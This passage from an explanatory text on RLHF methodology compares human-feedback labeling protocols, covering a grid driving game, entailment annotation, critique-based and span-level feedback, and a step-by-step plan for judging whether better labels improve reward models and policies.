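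If the target is what a particular user wants, his own choice seems a suitable standard only when the raters know what he knew. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a user who asked about the bad effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether they resembled what he had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, as did all three unaided raters, at 50% confidence, while all three raters with AI help chose the other. The raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, in which the movie presumably came up, and without it the question about the movie could reasonably look like a mistake. The paper concludes that disagreeing with the user's choice can't establish a reasoning error here.

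### Raters in a game with a known reward

The clearest experiment that follows a protocol from labels to policies uses a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught raters its rules. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The raters then compared short stretches of driving. The learning algorithm received only their choices, but the researchers could calculate the right choice for every pair.

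What counts as right depends on the target, and the researchers tested two. Under partial return, the better path is the one with the larger sum of rewards. Under regret, it is the one whose moves fall less far short of the best available. For each move, regret is

V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

where V*(s) is the most reward the vehicle can expect from position s, and Q*(s,a) is the most it can expect after making move a there. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may have a larger sum and yet show worse driving. In the paper's own illustration, partial return tells a learner that winning a lottery beats losing it, and regret tells it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

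The researchers randomly assigned raters to a control group or to a changed protocol. In one change, they showed raters each path's partial return or regret, which is possible only if the true reward is known. In another, they taught raters to calculate that quantity themselves. In a further experiment, raters learned the calculation in the driving game and then labeled a space game with different rewards. The simplest change replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

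The percentages below are the shares of labels that match the target. The last column compares how often the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy. A policy is near-optimal if it scores above 0.9 under the true reward, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

| Change | Target | Control labels | New labels | Near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
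| Values on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training in another game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |

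In the third row, the labels improved by nearly 22 points, but the policies got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the pairs of paths that raters saw. Suppose the learner wrongly adds 2 to the reward for every move, so that each move gains a point instead of losing one. If both paths in a pair have three moves, both totals rise by 6 and the difference between them stays the same, so no choice between them can reveal the error. But a policy trained on this reward does best by driving around forever. A comparison in which one path ends early would reveal the error, because that path stops collecting the extra points when it ends. The randomly generated paths contained too few such pairs.

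The researchers tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early, with labels calculated from the true reward. Near-optimal policies became more common for every group's data. The training had improved the labels, but accurate labels weren't enough to learn the reward without pairs like these.

Two rows show the opposite mismatch. When raters learned about regret in another game, or answered the question about decision-making, their labels matched regret no better than the control group's, yet the policies improved. Chance could explain this. These experiments had only nine or ten raters in each group, and the researchers compared the policy results by eye. They repeated the learning with ten random seeds, but the seeds only split the same labels differently, so the results don't show how much the policies would vary with new raters.

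A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. In this version, a question meant to focus raters on expected outcomes did not significantly change how well their choices matched that target, but it significantly moved their choices toward regret. The researchers could detect this shift only because they scored the choices against more than one target.

The interventions themselves may not help a chatbot developer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training compares single responses, where these targets differ little.

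### Judging protocols by other tasks

An earlier paper, *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), judged protocols by whether their data helped a model learn other tasks. The data were for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The usual protocol shows annotators a sentence and asks them to write a new one for each of these three relations. Annotators fall into habits that give the answer away. For example, 231 of the 255 new sentences containing "never" that this protocol produced were contradictions.

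Bowman and colleagues tried four alternatives and collected 8,500 examples under each protocol. One gave annotators a paragraph instead of a sentence. Two had annotators edit pre-filled text, which was either a copy of the original sentence or a similar one. The last showed a second sentence for contrast and asked for statements that were true, or false, only of the first. To measure how much the annotators' wording gave away the label, the researchers trained models that saw only the new sentence. They then trained ordinary models on each dataset, trained them further on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, and compared the results.

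| Protocol | Accuracy from the new sentence alone | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa model | SuperGLUE, XLNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entailment data | | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Usual protocol | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit a copy | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two answers only) | 56.9% | 69.2 | 66.3 |

The alternatives reduced the giveaways, but the usual protocol produced the best results on other tasks. Bowman and colleagues suggest that free writing encourages useful variety in the training data and that the giveaways are a tolerable side effect. They call the result conclusively negative. It is strong evidence against a large benefit from the alternatives, but the RoBERTa result depends heavily on one pronoun-resolution task, where the usual protocol led by 9 to 12 points and few models in the study beat chance.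 With XLNet, that lead mostly vanished, and the overall gaps were 0.4 to 1.4 points.

SuperGLUE's labels came from other sources, so a model couldn't score well by repeating the new annotators' mistakes. That makes the test fairly independent, but it measures only how useful the new labels are for eight particular tasks. Nobody checked the new labels, so the experiment can't show which protocol's labels were most accurate. The researchers also ran the protocols one after another with overlapping annotators, who had received more feedback by the time they reached the alternatives. That should have helped the alternatives, so it doesn't explain why they lost.

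### Critiques and highlighted passages

Two recent studies collect richer feedback than a choice between responses. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study reward models that write a critique of two responses before picking one. With only two options, such a model can easily pick correctly for bad reasons. Their training set has 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human-written critiques. An AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns these critiques into lists of points that a good assessment should cover, and the reward model is rewarded during training for covering points of this kind.

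To compare reward models, the researchers trained the same starting policy on the same prompts for 100 steps against each one. Programs score IFEval by checking whether responses follow instructions such as word limits, and AI judges score the other two benchmarks.

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on choices alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
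| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The reward model trained on choices alone raised the policy's scores from AI judges but didn't make the policy follow checkable instructions any better. EnGRICH improved all three scores, so its gain doesn't depend entirely on AI judges' preferences. Its policy succeeded on 18 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than the policy trained with choices alone. The difference is modest, and Li and colleagues report only one score for each policy, without saying how much it varies between training runs.

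This design isolates the effect of the reward model, because everything else about the policy's training stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of the human critiques, because the two reward models also differ in their training rewards, the guidance they received when their first attempts failed, and the help from Qwen3.7-Max.

In a second experiment in the paper, Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 pairs and their preference labels. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks rose with the number of critiques, and different prompts, responses or choices can't explain the increase. But critiques take extra human time, and the result doesn't show that they are worth the money. The human critiques also come from the same dataset as one of the seven benchmarks. Replacing them with AI-written critiques would show how much the human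 writers contributed.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked and mark the reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a preference pair, with the new version preferred to the one before it. The annotators also chose between the two original responses, which provided ordinary preference labels for comparison.

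Four people judged the resulting policies on 40 prompts, and the researchers converted their verdicts into Elo ratings. The policy trained on rewrites scored 1634 and the policy trained on ordinary choices scored 1465, a 169-point gap that corresponds to the rewrite policy winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of roughly 51% to 81%. An AI judge that compared the policies on more prompts found a larger and much more certain gap.

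CH-Wang and colleagues dealt well with annotation time and the number of preference pairs. Highlighting and comparing took 455 seconds per pair of responses, against 419 for comparing alone. The rewrites supplied 1,303 preference pairs, against 277 ordinary ones, but a policy trained on only 277 of the rewrite pairs still scored 1620, so the number of pairs explains little of the advantage.

The two kinds of label also came with different responses. An ordinary pair contains two answers that the model happened to produce, while a rewritten pair contains one that it tried to improve. Training on improved text could help even if the highlights were useless. The researchers say they haven't tried the control for this, a policy trained on rewrites that the model made without human feedback.

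The policies trained on rewrites differed in two smaller ways. They started from a model already trained on the final rewrites, though this training alone left the human rating almost unchanged (1377, compared with 1383 for the original model). They also used a different loss, because the researchers picked the best one for each kind of data. The judges gave only overall preferences. Since every response answered a question about a supplied document, the researchers could have added an independent standard with moderate effort by counting claims that the document didn't support.

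### A full comparison, step by step

These experiments suggest a procedure for the developer with the fact-checking step.

1. Fix the target in writing, with rules for disputed cases, before collecting labels. "Makes fewer false claims about checkable facts" is specific enough to score. In the driving game, one control group's labels matched partial return 54% of the time and regret 69% of the time, so a researcher who chose the target afterward could have made the same labels look poor or decent.

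2. Have randomly assigned raters label the same pairs under both protocols during the same weeks. No rater should see a pair twice. The developer should record who quits and which pairs they skip, because if the search tool drives away fast or careless raters, the remaining group may be more accurate for that reason alone. That may be a real benefit of the protocol, but it isn't an effect of the search results.

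3. Score the labels on a checked subset. The checkers shouldn't see the labels, the protocol that produced them or anything the search tool displayed to raters. If the protocols disagree on a share d of pairs, and the new label is right on a share h of those, then the new protocol's accuracy exceeds the old one's by d(2h − 1). With d at 20% and h at 60%, the gain is 4 points, and detecting it takes about 190 checked disagreements, or some 950 pairs labeled under both protocols. The developer should also check a random sample of agreements, since that is where errors common to both protocols will be.

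4. Train reward models with several seeds, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending. The base model, loss and filters should be the same for both protocols. Drawing a different random group of raters for each run makes the spread of results include differences between raters, which reshuffling one set of labels can't do.

5. Test every reward model on both protocols' held-out labels and on the checked labels. The checked labels settle what the crossed table leaves open.

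6. Optimize policies against each reward model over the same range of KL divergence, measuring known failures, such as confident errors, separately from average quality. A policy trained on deliberately damaged labels shows what the experiment can detect.

7. Judge the policies by a standard that neither protocol produced. For factual prompts, that means new questions with answers from sources other than the raters' search tool. A win rate from human or AI judges can go beside this result but shouldn't replace it.

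A developer who can't afford all of these steps should pay for the first three, which assess label quality without any training runs. The remaining steps test whether better labels affect the product.

### Reading the pattern of results

The steps can give conflicting results, and the pattern of results often shows where to look next. In the table, "better" means that the new protocol beat the old one by more than the noise. The comparison is against the checked standard unless the table names another judge.

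| Labels | Reward model | Policy | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Training passes on the improvement in the labels | Repeat at equal cost |
| Better | Better | Same | The policy has reached its limit, or the test is too weak | See whether damaged labels lower policy quality |
| Better | Same | Same | The reward model can't detect what raters now notice, or the pairs leave something out | Try a stronger base model and add missing kinds of pair |
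| Better | Better at equal count, worse at equal cost | Worse at equal cost | Each label is better, but there are too few | Use the new protocol only where raters often err |
| Better | Better | Worse | Reward gaps or rare high-scoring errors mislead the optimizer | Rescale the rewards and sort responses by type of failure |
| Same | Better | Better | Something other than accuracy changed, such as the loss or the mix of pairs, or the result is luck | Retrain on the old labels with everything else matched |
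| Same or worse | Same or worse | Better only to human or AI judges | The judges share the raters' bias | Tell some judges the right answers |

In the second and third rows, a developer who looked only at policies would wrongly reject the fact-checking step. The driving game was an extreme case, in which better labels led to worse policies. The right response there was to add a kind of pair that the dataset lacked. Returning to the old labels would have lost the improvement in labeling.

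### Whether the circle ever closes

A skeptic can object that the independent standard also depends on human judgment. Someone wrote down the bridge's opening date, chose the experts, wrote the tests for the code and decided that a coin was worth one point. If human judgment is unreliable enough to need checking, the standard needs checking too, and so does anything used to check it.

The objection is right that no standard is free of judgment. But comparing two protocols doesn't require a perfect one. If the standard is right on a share s of pairs and its errors are unrelated to those of either protocol, the agreement formula gives

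measured difference = (2s − 1) × true difference in accuracy.

An 8-point improvement would measure as 5.6 points against a standard that is right 85% of the time, but the better protocol would still score higher. The developer needs a standard whose errors are unrelated to the change he made, which is easier to find than one that makes no errors.

He can also use several standards with different sources of error. A newspaper archive may misprint a date, an engineer may misremember it, and a planted error may be too obvious. These failures are largely unrelated, so if all three standards favor the fact-checking protocol, a skeptic has to suppose that each erred for a different reason but in the same direction.

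This reply depends on the errors being independent, and agreement between standards, like agreement between raters, doesn't prove that they are. Suppose two standards are each right on 85% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of pairs, and 97% of those shared verdicts are right. Now suppose that both are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, because both rely on the same mistaken encyclopedia, and that their other errors are independent. They then agree on 91% of pairs, but only 89% of the shared verdicts are right. The developer therefore has to check where each standard gets its information.

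For some questions, there is no standard independent of the judgments in dispute. Jain and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may already be such a domain, and they expect expert reference labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve. A developer can still test the protocol on related questions with checkable answers and assume that it works similarly on the rest. That assumption is weakest for the questions where the developer most needs it, because whatever makes them uncheckable may also make them difficult for raters. For those questions, the developer can measure whether the new labels are closer to what particular people conclude after longer thought, with more evidence and after hearing objections. Comparing the judgments of those people, the raters and the AI judges won't reveal a blind spot they all share.
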